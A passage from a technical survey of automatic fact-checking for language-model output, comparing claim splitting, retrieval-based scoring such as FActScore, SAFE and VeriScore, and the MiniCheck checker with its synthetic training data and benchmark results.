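| Minimum, tuned threshold | the lowest score is at least 0.4 | 0.10, reject | 0.45, accept |
| Strict conjunction | every score is at least 0.5 | reject | reject |

The mean accepts the statue sentence because two good scores make up for one very bad one. The minimum and strict conjunction would always agree if they used the same threshold. They differ on the invented claim only because the example assumes that someone tuned the minimum's threshold to 0.4 on labelled data, while strict conjunction uses the checker's existing verdicts.

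Requiring every subclaim to be supported is closest to the definition of grounding, but one mistake can then decide the verdict, as with the minimum in SummaC. Kamoi and colleagues found the minimum too sensitive to mistakes in classifying or splitting claims, so they chose the harmonic mean as a compromise.

### How splitting changed the scores

Subclaims are often easier to judge than whole claims. Given the right source sentences, GPT-4 judged 92 of 100 subclaims correctly but only 77 of 100 claims. Kamoi and colleagues therefore tested whether a classifier would judge claims better by scoring their subclaims. They ran several T5 classifiers on WiCE, first on each whole claim and then on its subclaims, combining the subclaim scores by harmonic mean. All but the first classifier use the 3-billion-parameter version of T5.

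| Training data | Accuracy, whole | Accuracy, split | AUC, whole | AUC, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI (smaller T5) | 70.7 | 70.1 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| Adversarial NLI | 75.1 | 71.5 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| DocNLI (long documents) | 62.8 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| WiCE | 77.1 | 82.4 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Adversarial NLI and WiCE | 79.1 | 80.7 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

Splitting raised the AUC of all five, though two of the gains could be chance. Accuracy rose for three and fell for two. A likely reason for the difference is that accuracy depends on a threshold and AUC does not. Splitting can improve the ranking of the claims while shifting their scores enough that the old threshold no longer works well.

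Kamoi and colleagues also tested splitting on three older datasets, but the paper gives two conflicting sets of AUC figures for them. In both sets, splitting raises the smaller T5's AUC on long claims from VitaminC and PAWS by 2.4 to 7.0 points. The sets disagree on whether splitting helps or hurts the larger T5 on PAWS and the smaller T5 on news summaries.

### What a split can lose

Crowdworkers checked GPT-3.5's splits of 700 claims and found an error in 8.6% of them, usually a missing piece of information. Kamoi and colleagues corrected these errors by hand in the validation and test data, but a checker in live use works from uncorrected splits, so it never tests the information they leave out.

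One sentence reports that Howard lives in Camden with his wife Cerys, a doctor, and their dog Archie. Its four subclaims are that Howard lives in Camden, his wife Cerys is a doctor, they have a dog named Archie, and Archie is a Jack Russell Terrier. None of them includes the claim that Howard lives with Cerys, so all four could pass even if the source reported that she had moved to Leeds.

A relation between two events can disappear in the same way. Another claim is that Elisabeth Murdoch set up Shine Limited after she quit as a broadcaster. GPT-3.5 wrote one subclaim about founding the company and another about quitting, and neither included the word "after". A source that put the events in the opposite order could still support both subclaims.

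Splitting can also attach a detail to the wrong thing. The paper's example is a sentence that describes a 17th-century fresco around a 13th-century icon of the Madonna and ends with the date 1638 and the painter Mario Balassi. GPT-3.5 produced the subclaim that Balassi painted the icon in 1638, which cannot be right for a 13th-century icon. A good checker would reject this subclaim, even though the writer probably never meant it.

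Newer systems still make such errors. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 splits. Eleven (9%) had problems, including five small changes of meaning and two unresolved pronouns. But most were minor, and correcting them changed the final scores by an average of only 0.006 across all 120 splits.

Even when a claim is split perfectly, the checker's errors on subclaims can make its verdict on the whole claim less reliable. Suppose it judges 90% of subclaims correctly, whether supported or not, its errors are independent, and it accepts a claim only if it judges every subclaim supported. It then accepts a fully supported claim with three subclaims only 0.9³ = 73% of the time, and one with six subclaims 53% of the time. If one of three subclaims is unsupported, it rejects the claim 92% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is therefore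 82% on three-part claims, compared with 90% on subclaims. If the same checker could judge whole claims correctly 85% of the time, it would do better without splitting them. Real errors are not independent, so the actual loss is usually smaller.

### Putting the context back

Decontextualisation means rewriting a subclaim so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "He was 25 at the time" might become "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out". The rewriting model uses the surrounding sentences, and sometimes the user's question, to replace pronouns and vague references.

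Adding too much detail to a statement gives the checker more to verify. If the rewritten version begins "The English guitarist George Harrison", the checker also has to find support for "English", which was not in the original sentence. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that the smallest possible facts are the wrong unit for checking because they lack context. They propose that a statement should be clear on its own and that the rewriting should add as little as possible. For some statements these two criteria conflict. Kamoi and colleagues note that identifying the fresco in their example would take so much added detail that splitting would lose some of its benefit.

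Decontextualisation did not raise scores when the checker already had the right source. *MiniCheck* tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven datasets to stand alone, which changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. GPT-4's balanced accuracy as a checker stayed at 75.3%, and none of the seven smaller checkers improved. Adding the surrounding text to WiCE claims did not help either. Both papers say this is because a cited page is usually about the right person or event, so a checker can guess who "he" is. They say context should matter more when a system must first search for a source, as FActScore and SAFE do when they check "atomic facts" in biographies and other long answers.

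### Whether splitting is necessary

*MiniCheck* also tested splitting on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets that includes WiCE. It used WiCE's splitting prompt, counted a claim as supported only if every part was, and concluded that splitting was not needed. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the checkers it tested. The last two are the paper's own small models, trained to check every part of a claim at once.

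| Checker | WiCE, whole | WiCE, split | All ten, whole | All ten, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.4 | 77.6 | 75.3 | 75.6 |
| QAFactEval | 62.5 | 59.1 | 66.5 | 64.6 |
| SummaC, best sentence | 62.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| AlignScore | 66.0 | 63.9 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | 69.4 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 72.2 | 72.9 | 74.7 | 73.3 |

Splitting claims into subclaims changes the score on the full collection by anywhere from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 1.9. It also takes two to four times as much computation, because the checker runs once per subclaim. On WiCE alone the changes are larger but include both gains and losses, and with 358 test claims some of them are probably noise.

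This contradicts the WiCE results less than it seems to. The clearest gains there were in AUC, when scores were combined with a harmonic mean, while *MiniCheck* used strict conjunction and a fixed threshold. When Kamoi and colleagues measured accuracy, their results were mixed too. The main practical reason to split a claim is to find which part is wrong, but balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact doesn't measure this, because the benchmark merges partially supported claims with unsupported ones. The same is true of newer models' WiCE scores in the current ranking.

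Hu, Long and Wang (2024) observe in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that other studies conflict as well. One possible explanation is that splitting a claim helps only if each subclaim comes with its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this on 399 rumours from Twitter in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. For each subclaim, annotators marked the relevant passages of news articles and judged whether the subclaim was true, false or unverified. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether the whole rumour was true.

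The model reached a macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for "true" and "false") of 0.564 when given the unsplit rumour and all its evidence. It reached 0.627 when given the subclaims, the annotators' verdicts on them and the matching passages. Repeating all the evidence after every subclaim gave 0.587, which was not clearly better than no splitting. The best result depended on the annotators' verdicts, which a working checker would not have. Without them, the score fell to 0.549, even with the matching passages. On MMM-Fact, a larger fact-checking collection, splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

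### VeriTrail: subclaims as a guide to the evidence

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) splits claims to find evidence but gives the verdict on the whole claim. The paper's example is "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare". One text may mention the first acquisition, another the second, and a third the strategy, so that only the three together support the claim.

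VeriTrail is for text that a model produces in several steps, such as a book summary made from chapter summaries. It checks each claim as follows:

1. Split the claim, then try to split each part again. Stop when nothing splits further or after 20 attempts.
2. Give a language model the texts from which the final output was written, and have it select every sentence that strongly implies that the claim or any subclaim is true or false.
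3. Ask for one verdict on the whole claim: fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive.
4. Move back to the texts from which those texts were written, and repeat until the evidence comes from the original source.

Repeated splitting makes the search less likely to overlook a detail, and the claim that receives the verdict keeps relations such as "as part of". The selected sentences also help trace errors. If the chapter summaries support a claim but the chapters do not, the model probably made the error when summarising the chapters.

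Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. Set to stop checking a claim after one negative verdict, VeriTrail reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6% on the books and 83.0% on the news. The best alternative gave the most similar source passages to the same model, GPT-4o, and reached 76.5% and 74.0%. AlignScore reached 67.5% and 62.7%.

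When VeriTrail required three negative verdicts in a row before rejecting a claim, it accepted 97% of the supported news claims, up from 76%, but caught only 56% of the unsupported ones, down from 90%. The comparisons with other methods do not show how much the splitting contributed, because only VeriTrail used the intermediate summaries.

### Fitting the split to the checker

The best size for a subclaim seems to depend on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that a checker built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model did not do best on the smallest facts. Its remedy is a small model that learns when to split a claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) instead uses fixed limits to stop a splitter from breaking a claim into too many fragments.

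Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained the splitter itself. Their 8-billion-parameter model works through four steps in one response:

1. Find the part of the sentence that evidence could confirm or refute.
2. Decontextualise it, using the user's question and the two sentences on either side.
3. List the relations that the subclaims must preserve, such as cause, time, comparison and negation.
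4. Write the subclaims.

The model first learned from splits produced by a much larger model, then was trained further by reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first was for subclaims that led to the right verdict from a fixed checker, a 7-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck. The second came from a language model that rated the subclaims against a checklist, including whether they kept every necessary qualifier. The third was for correct formatting.

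The trained splitter led to an average macro-F1 of 71.8% across six test settings. The same instructions without training gave 69.2%, and an earlier prompt called VeriScore gave 69.8%. FActScore's prompt, which aims for the smallest facts, gave 65.5%. It produced an average of 23 subclaims per text, while the trained splitter produced eight. The 2025 method that learns when to split produced fewer than two and scored 65.9%, so splitting too little did about as badly as splitting too much. All these systems searched for their own evidence, and some of the gain may come from subclaims that work better as search queries.

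## FActScore and SAFE: checking against retrieved knowledge

When a chatbot answers from memory, a checker has no source to compare the answer with, so it first has to find evidence, usually on Wikipedia or through a web search. If the checker then marks a claim as unsupported, the claim may be false, the search may have missed the right page, or the knowledge base may not contain the fact.

Evidence that directly contradicts a claim is rare. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators compare 320 claims from language models' answers with up to ten Google results each. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted nine and left 135 undecided. A checker with only two labels would mark both the nine contradicted claims and the 135 undecided ones as unsupported.

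### FActScore: the share of supported facts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, scored biographies written by language models. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific statements that are hard to dispute, and because Wikipedia covers people well. Their automatic checker works in four steps:

1. Split the biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, does the splitting, much as GPT-3.5 did for WiCE.
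2. For each fact, retrieve five passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
3. Give a language model the passages and the fact, and ask "True or False?"
4. Divide the number of supported facts by the total.

For an answer y with atomic facts A and a knowledge source C,

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ over a in A of 1[C supports a],

where 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. A model's FActScore is the mean of f(y) over all the prompts it answers.

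The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions.

FActScore measures only precision, so a model can score well by writing little or by refusing hard questions. Min and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of prompts answered and the number of facts per answer. The FActScore package on PyPI adds a length penalty that is not in the paper's formula. By default, it lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts (about two sentences).

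Freelancers also labelled the facts by hand, for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems made more errors later in a biography than at the start.

### Good averages from unreliable verdicts

Min and colleagues report that their automatic score comes within 2 points of the score from human labels, but no single checker came that close for all three systems. The table shows the FActScores, in per cent, that people and four automatic checkers gave. LLaMA is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The word test hides each word of a fact in turn and estimates how likely that word is. A fact passes only if LLaMA and the word test both accept it.

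| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA with passages and word test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Without passages, ChatGPT accepted far too many facts, including most of its own errors. With passages, it still accepted too many facts from two of the systems. LLaMA with the word test scored those two almost exactly right but scored PerplexityAI about ten points too low.

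As with AutoAIS, a checker's average score can be close to the human score because opposite mistakes cancel out. On ChatGPT's biographies, LLaMA with the word test was only 0.4 points off the human score, while ChatGPT with passages was 6.8 points off. Yet ChatGPT was better at finding individual unsupported facts, with an F1 of 80.2 against 70.5. LLaMA with the word test is therefore better for comparing models, while ChatGPT with passages is better for correcting a text.

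The scores are of little use, even for comparing models, unless the same checker produced them. The two recommended checkers' scores for twelve models, listed on PyPI, have a correlation of 0.99, but one checker gives GPT-4 73.1% and the other gives it 59.9%.

Min and colleagues also tried checking facts by question answering, which did worse than asking "True or False?" when both methods used retrieved passages. To test the fact that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the checker generated the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and found the answer "Vice President". Oboh was both, but the checker rejected the fact because "Vice President" didn't match "architect".

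### SAFE: searching the web

Wei and colleagues designed SAFE in 2024 for subjects beyond biography, and it uses Google Search instead of one Wikipedia page. This creates a problem that FActScore does not have. "His notable film credits include The Game" is clear enough if the checker searches only the page of the actor Lanny Flaherty, but it makes a poor web query. As Song and colleagues describe it, SAFE checks an answer as follows:

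1. Split the answer into facts, using FActScore's prompt with a short task description added.
2. Have a language model rewrite each fact to replace pronouns and other vague references.
3. Have the model decide whether each fact is relevant enough to check. If the question is about the Eiffel Tower, for example, this step should remove a statement about the Nile.
4. Search Google for evidence on each remaining fact, and have the model judge whether the results support it.

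SAFE's relevance filter can remove relevant claims. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's first three steps on five texts and found that the filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these was the construction date of Castello Maniace, a castle in Sicily, in an answer to a question about beautiful castles. If such a claim is false, removing it raises the score.

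Song and colleagues also doubt that SAFE works equally well on all subjects. Its developers applied it to 38 topics but measured its accuracy only on FActScore's biographies.

SAFE's score, F1@K, combines precision with recall. Nobody can list everything that a good answer should contain, so recall counts supported facts up to a chosen number K. If an answer has |C| facts and the evidence supports S of them,

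P = S / |C|,  R = min(S / K, 1),  F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

and the score is 0 if S is 0. VeriScore, the checker that Song and colleagues built, uses the same formula. They set K to the median number of facts in the answers of all the models they tested, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a set of everyday chatbot conversations.

A high K favours long answers. On a set of short factual questions where K was 4, the evidence supported 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims and 72.7% of those from Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model. Haiku still got the higher VeriScore, because it made 5.5 claims per answer and GPT-4o made 3.4.

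### Both scores on one short answer

Suppose a chatbot is asked about George Harrison and replies: "Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles and wrote 'Here Comes the Sun'. His first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in 1971." This gives four facts:

- Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles.
- Harrison wrote "Here Comes the Sun".
- *Wonderwall Music* was Harrison's first solo album.
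- *Wonderwall Music* came out in 1971.

The date is wrong, but the rest is right. The two-sentence source at the start did not mention "Here Comes the Sun", so a grounding check had to reject the claim about that song. A checker that can search Wikipedia should accept it.

FActScore is 3/4, or 75%, before the length penalty. With K set to 6, recall is 3/6 and F1@6 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25, or 60%. The table shows three more variations.

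| Answer | Facts | Supported | FActScore | Recall | F1@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 4 | 3 | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| As written, but the search misses the song | 4 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| First fact only | 1 | 1 | 100% | 17% | 29% |
| With three trivial facts added | 7 | 6 | 86% | 100% | 92% |

One failed search lowers the answer's FActScore by 25 points and its F1@6 by 20, even though the answer hasn't changed. F1@6 includes recall, so the one-fact answer doesn't get the perfect score it gets on FActScore. But including recall also means that padding raises the score more. If the chatbot adds that the Beatles were a band, that *Wonderwall Music* is an album and that Harrison was a musician, FActScore rises by 11 points and F1@6 by 32.

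### Claims that nobody can or needs to check

Splitting can produce such padding even if the chatbot did not write any. SAFE extracted four facts from one statement about Longwood House, starting with the fact that it is a place and ending with the fact that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. It also extracted "3.2 is a number". Other extracted claims, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV", cannot be checked. Such claims lower the score of a text with anecdotes or opinions, even if it has no factual errors.

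VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims. Each describes one event or state and keeps the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. The extraction model works on one sentence at a time but also receives up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns without SAFE's separate rewriting step. It extracted an average of 0.03 claims per sentence from stories and 2.31 from continuations of non-fiction books.

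Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. But the comparison left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money, and the filter might have removed some of the claims the annotators disliked.

VeriScore's claims are also harder to verify. For example, one claim is that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation would not show that the victory strengthened the reputation. Song and colleagues found that claims from answers to everyday questions averaged 12 words, compared with seven for FActScore's facts, and that checkers are likely to leave such long claims undecided.

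VeriScore took about four hours on one graphics processor to extract claims from 400 answers, so *VeriFastScore* (2025) introduced a faster version. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5, to measure how well a new training method reduces false claims.

### When the search fails

Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave when it was supplied with retrieved passages. In 70% of them, the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact. In another 17%, irrelevant passages caused the error. Only 3% were mistakes ChatGPT made with the right passage alone. Some facts are hard to check with any passage search. For example, a checker may have to read a whole page to establish that an actor did not appear in a film.

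Gaps in Wikipedia were a smaller problem. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 unsupported facts about little-known people and found support for only three. One was that Hibo Wardere, a campaigner against female genital mutilation, had published a memoir. The score therefore counts some true statements as errors.

More searching often leaves a claim undecided. When Song and colleagues read the full web pages behind the search results for 15 undecided claims, they could confirm only one. Two others were too vague to check, and further searches on the remaining twelve found only weak evidence against one of them.

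Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, offer a more detailed list of what can go wrong. Their system searches Wikipedia, writes 16 draft verdicts, uses an entailment classifier to choose one, and answers "uncertain" if its confidence is too low. They sort its errors into six groups:

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search does not deliver the right evidence | The page is about someone with the same name |
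| Insufficient or ambiguous evidence | The evidence cannot settle the claim | The claim gives no date, or sources disagree |
| Reasoning | The language model misreads the evidence | It overlooks "only" or compares two dates wrongly |
| Citation | The cited passage does not support the verdict | The page is right but the lines are wrong |
| Selection | The classifier chooses the wrong draft | It mistakes contradiction for entailment |
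| Confidence | The system answers or abstains when it should not | It abstains although its verdict was right |

Retrieval errors were the largest group among 250 errors labelled by hand, and most of them came from a page about the wrong person or thing. The classifier's confidence was also highest for these errors, because a passage about a namesake can match a claim almost word for word.

FActScore avoids this problem by searching only the right person's page, but somebody must know in advance which page is right. People make the same mistake. Two of Min and colleagues' annotators disagreed because one had confused Carlos Alfonso with Carlos J. Alfonso.

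Better retrieval helps more on some datasets than on others. When Dixit and Pandey gave their system the correct documents, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 84.3% on WiCE, but only from 84.7% to 86.8% on FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia articles. They mark some other figures in their appendix as placeholders, so these results need some caution too.

### Sources that conflict

FActScore assumes that its source is consistent, but even Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself. Its text gave 2009 as the year the politician Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See, while a table gave 2008. VeriScore does not try to resolve such conflicts. If one search result supports part of a claim and another contradicts it, the claim counts as unsupported. This happened with only seven of the 320 claims that Song and colleagues had annotated.

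On social media, conflict is more common and often deliberate. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreement between sources about the same fact from conflicting verdicts on a claim's subclaims. The second kind arises when, for example, a post cites a real rise in excess deaths but wrongly blames it on vaccines.

Their method, CoVer, weighs each piece of evidence instead of counting sources, because a false story may circulate more widely than its correction:

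1. A language model decides whether each item supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant.
2. It rates the item from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how directly it addresses the claim, whether names, dates and places match, how reliable the source is, and how much factual content it has.
3. The mean of the four ratings is the item's weight, and the side with the greater total weight wins. A tie counts as refuted.
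4. The model checks whether the winning side's better evidence entails the claim. If so, it checks again that the evidence does more than repeat a rumour or headline.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoVer on posts from X where contributors to Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checks, disagreed about whether the post was misleading. Accuracy was 86.0%, but balanced accuracy was only 64.5%. Of the 33,686 posts in the dataset, 81% are labelled refuted, so a checker that refuted every post would come close to CoVer's accuracy. The labels also depend on how users rated the notes, and CoVer can use those ratings as evidence, so the ratings may partly reveal the labels.

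### Models that trust their own knowledge

Retrieving the right evidence helps only if the model judging the claim uses it. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models. Each model first judged each claim several times without evidence, and counted as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. If the model was right, it then received evidence that GPT-4o had altered to be false. If it was wrong, it received correct evidence. The table shows the results for confident verdicts, in per cent.

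| Model | Stayed right despite false evidence | Changed from wrong to right with correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7 | 40.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6 | 29.8 |
| Phi-4 | 49.4 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 30.0 | 30.8 |

None of the seven models corrected even half of its confident errors. Llama3-8B was the easiest to mislead. False evidence changed its verdict 70% of the time, and correct evidence only 31%. On events after its training data ended, however, correct evidence changed 95% of its confident wrong verdicts. Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, correcting 24% of its confident errors about new events. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the much larger Llama3-70B did better than Llama3-8B.

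Sun and colleagues want verdicts that are true, so they count resistance to false evidence as a strength. In a grounding check, the same resistance is an error, because the verdict should depend only on the evidence supplied. A model chosen for one task may therefore do badly at the other.

One proposed remedy for fact-checking is to run each claim several times with and without the evidence, and to use the model's verdict without the evidence only if it is clearly the more stable of the two. In a test where half the evidence was false, this method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy to 57.1%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. For GPT-4o-mini, the gain was only 0.1 points, to 61.3%.

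## MiniCheck: evidence spread over several sentences

A checker with the right source can still go wrong if the evidence for a claim is spread over several sentences. Multi-sentence inference means combining two or more source sentences that support the claim only together. George Harrison's age was an easy case because it required only one subtraction and the two sentences were next to each other. *MiniCheck* gives a harder example from an interview about airlines.

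One speaker, Lin, remarks that some airlines will blame factors outside their control, "like weather and now labor problems". The other, Trippler, replies that "those are in their control" but then adds: "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A generated summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. This sentence contains four facts:

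- Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control.
- Some airlines argue that labour problems are beyond their control.
- Experts disagree about the weather.
- Experts disagree about labour problems.

Trippler concedes the weather, so the third fact is wrong and a checker should reject the sentence.

SummaC's method cannot judge this reliably because it keeps only the highest score from any single source sentence. Trippler's "those" refers to the weather and labour problems in Lin's remark, so its meaning is unclear when the sentence is read alone. The concession about the weather then withdraws half of the reply, but a low score for one sentence cannot lower the maximum set by another. Even a corrected summary that mentioned only labour would probably fail, because no single sentence contains both the airlines' argument and the reply.

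MiniCheck attributes this failure to the training data. Existing entailment datasets contain few cases like this one, and datasets of real errors were small and needed for testing. MiniCheck therefore uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate training examples in two ways.

### From a claim to a document

The first method starts with about 400 sentences from Wikipedia and generates sources for them:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts.
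2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it together but not separately.
3. GPT-4 writes a one-paragraph news article that includes all these sentences but does not state any conclusion drawn from them. The article supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the article again with one sentence left out, so that one fact should lose its support.
5. GPT-3.5 merges different subsets of the facts into shorter claims, and the developers pair these with each version of the article.

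One claim is that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The article reports that the stadium used to hold 1,500 spectators and that a renovation doubled its capacity. It doesn't state the figure of 3,000, so a model has to multiply. The table shows how the labels change when the article lacks one piece of information.

| Article | Over 5,000 people are staying there | The capacity is 3,000 | Whole claim |
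|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the renovation | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Without the old capacity | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Without the number of people | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

FactCC's rules altered the claim, so a classifier could learn to spot an altered word. Here the claim stays the same and the source changes, so a classifier can't infer the label from the claim's wording.

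An article often still supports the claim after a sentence is removed. GPT-4 classified 53% of the shortened articles this way, and the developers discarded them.

### From a document to a claim

Articles that GPT-4 writes to order differ from real sources, so the second method starts with about 300 real news articles:

1. Cut the article into three chunks, and have GPT-4 summarise each in a sentence of at most 15 words.
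2. Split the summary sentence into facts.
3. Delete one sentence of the chunk at a time, and ask GPT-4 which facts the remaining text still supports.
4. Check the summary sentence against the other two chunks as well, because articles often give the same information twice.

For an article on the Hollywood strikes, GPT-4 wrote that production delays and postponed films had dashed hopes for the 2024 box office, "costing potentially $500 million". One sentence in the chunk puts the loss from three big films at perhaps $400 million, and another puts the loss from smaller films at $100 million or more. If either sentence is removed, the total no longer follows. An earlier chunk of the article also supports the claim, with an overall estimate of $400 million to $600 million.

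Many of these labels depend on GPT-4's judgements, and some are wrong. Three of the developers labelled 80 examples and agreed on a final answer for each. The automatic labels matched those answers for 80% of the examples from the first method and 78% from the second. The developers' initial labels matched them for 85% and 88% on average. In one debatable case, the claim is that a woman married James Ballard in Spean Bridge, but the source mentions only that the couple lived there after the wedding.

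Each method supplied 7,000 training examples. For two of their three models, the developers added 21,000 examples from Adversarial NLI that earlier classifiers had got wrong, for a total of 35,000, compared with AlignScore's 4.7 million. They put the examples based on real articles last in training so that the models would not adapt too closely to GPT-4's articles.

### What LLM-AggreFact contains

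To test these models, the developers combined ten existing datasets into the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. Its maintainers later added an eleventh, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues), which covers text that LLMs wrote from supplied passages or data. The RAGTruth counts below come from a test in *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Claims | Sources | Test claims | Unsupported |
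|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries from pre-LLM systems | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | Summaries from pre-LLM systems | BBC articles | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | LLM summaries on a given topic | Interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | LLM summaries on a given topic | City council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | Cited web pages | 358 | 69% |
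| REVEAL | Steps in LLMs' reasoning | Wikipedia paragraphs | 1,710 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | Cited web pages | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from LLM answers | Retrieved documents | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | Cited or retrieved documents | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | LLM answers to everyday questions | Documents chosen by people, by models or at random | 1,911 | 41% |
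| RAGTruth | LLM answers, news summaries and descriptions of data | Supplied passages or data | about 16,300 | 8% |

A positive label means the source fully supports the claim. Everything else counts as unsupported, including contradiction, partial support and a source on another subject. The developers left out SummEdits because its errors are artificial. They also left out FActScore's biographies because annotators may have checked a fact against a different page from the one a checker would receive.

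The main score is the mean of the balanced accuracies on all the datasets, so RAGTruth, which has more than half of the test claims, has the same weight as WiCE, which has 358.

### Scores, cost and thresholds

The largest MiniCheck model is a version of Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters. It reached 74.7% on the original ten datasets, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $107 with GPT-4 at early 2024 prices and $0.24 with MiniCheck, hence the paper's claim of a 400-fold saving.

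Such savings matter because a single text can require many checks. A short biography in FActScore contains 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers warn that checking a response with GPT-4 can easily cost ten times as much as generating it.

Part of the lead over AlignScore comes from a better-placed threshold. When the developers tuned the threshold for each dataset, the lead shrank from 4.3 points to 2.9. The threshold also accounts for part of the benefit of the generated examples. Without them, Flan-T5 scored 59.9%, almost 15 points lower, but tuning the threshold raised that to 69.1%, only six points below the tuned MiniCheck. The generated examples improved the model's judgments of evidence, but they also shifted its scores so that a threshold of 0.5 separated supported from unsupported claims more accurately.

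The developers also tried a shortcut, asking GPT-4 to write supporting and non-supporting texts in a single step. Models trained on these texts did worse on unseen examples from the two longer methods, and one did worse than guessing on claims that needed two sentences to support them. This shows that models learn something from the longer methods that they don't learn from the shortcut, although a test on generated examples favours models trained on similar ones.

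MiniCheck was trained to check all the facts in a sentence at once, so it should not need sentences split into separate facts. The test described earlier found no consistent benefit from splitting, which also doubled the cost of checking with GPT-4, to $212. Having GPT-4 judge every sentence of a TofuEval summary in one call, by contrast, cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72 and changed its score by less than a point on both interviews and meetings.

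### Longer chains of facts

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, asked whether MiniCheck's training claims were as complex as the claims LLMs write. They had GPT-4o turn each source into a graph, in which each link is a short statement about how two people, places or things are related. They counted how many connected links each supported claim relied on. "The lead guitarist of the Beatles released his first solo album in November 1968" relies on two links, one from the Beatles to George Harrison and one from Harrison to the album.

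Of the claims from MiniCheck's second method, 71% relied on a single link, compared with 43% to 51% of the LLM claims in RAGTruth, and 6% relied on three or more, compared with 16% to 25%. But a long sentence can contain several links, so these figures do not show how many source sentences a claim needs. The comparison also leaves out MiniCheck's first method, which was designed to require pairs of sentences.

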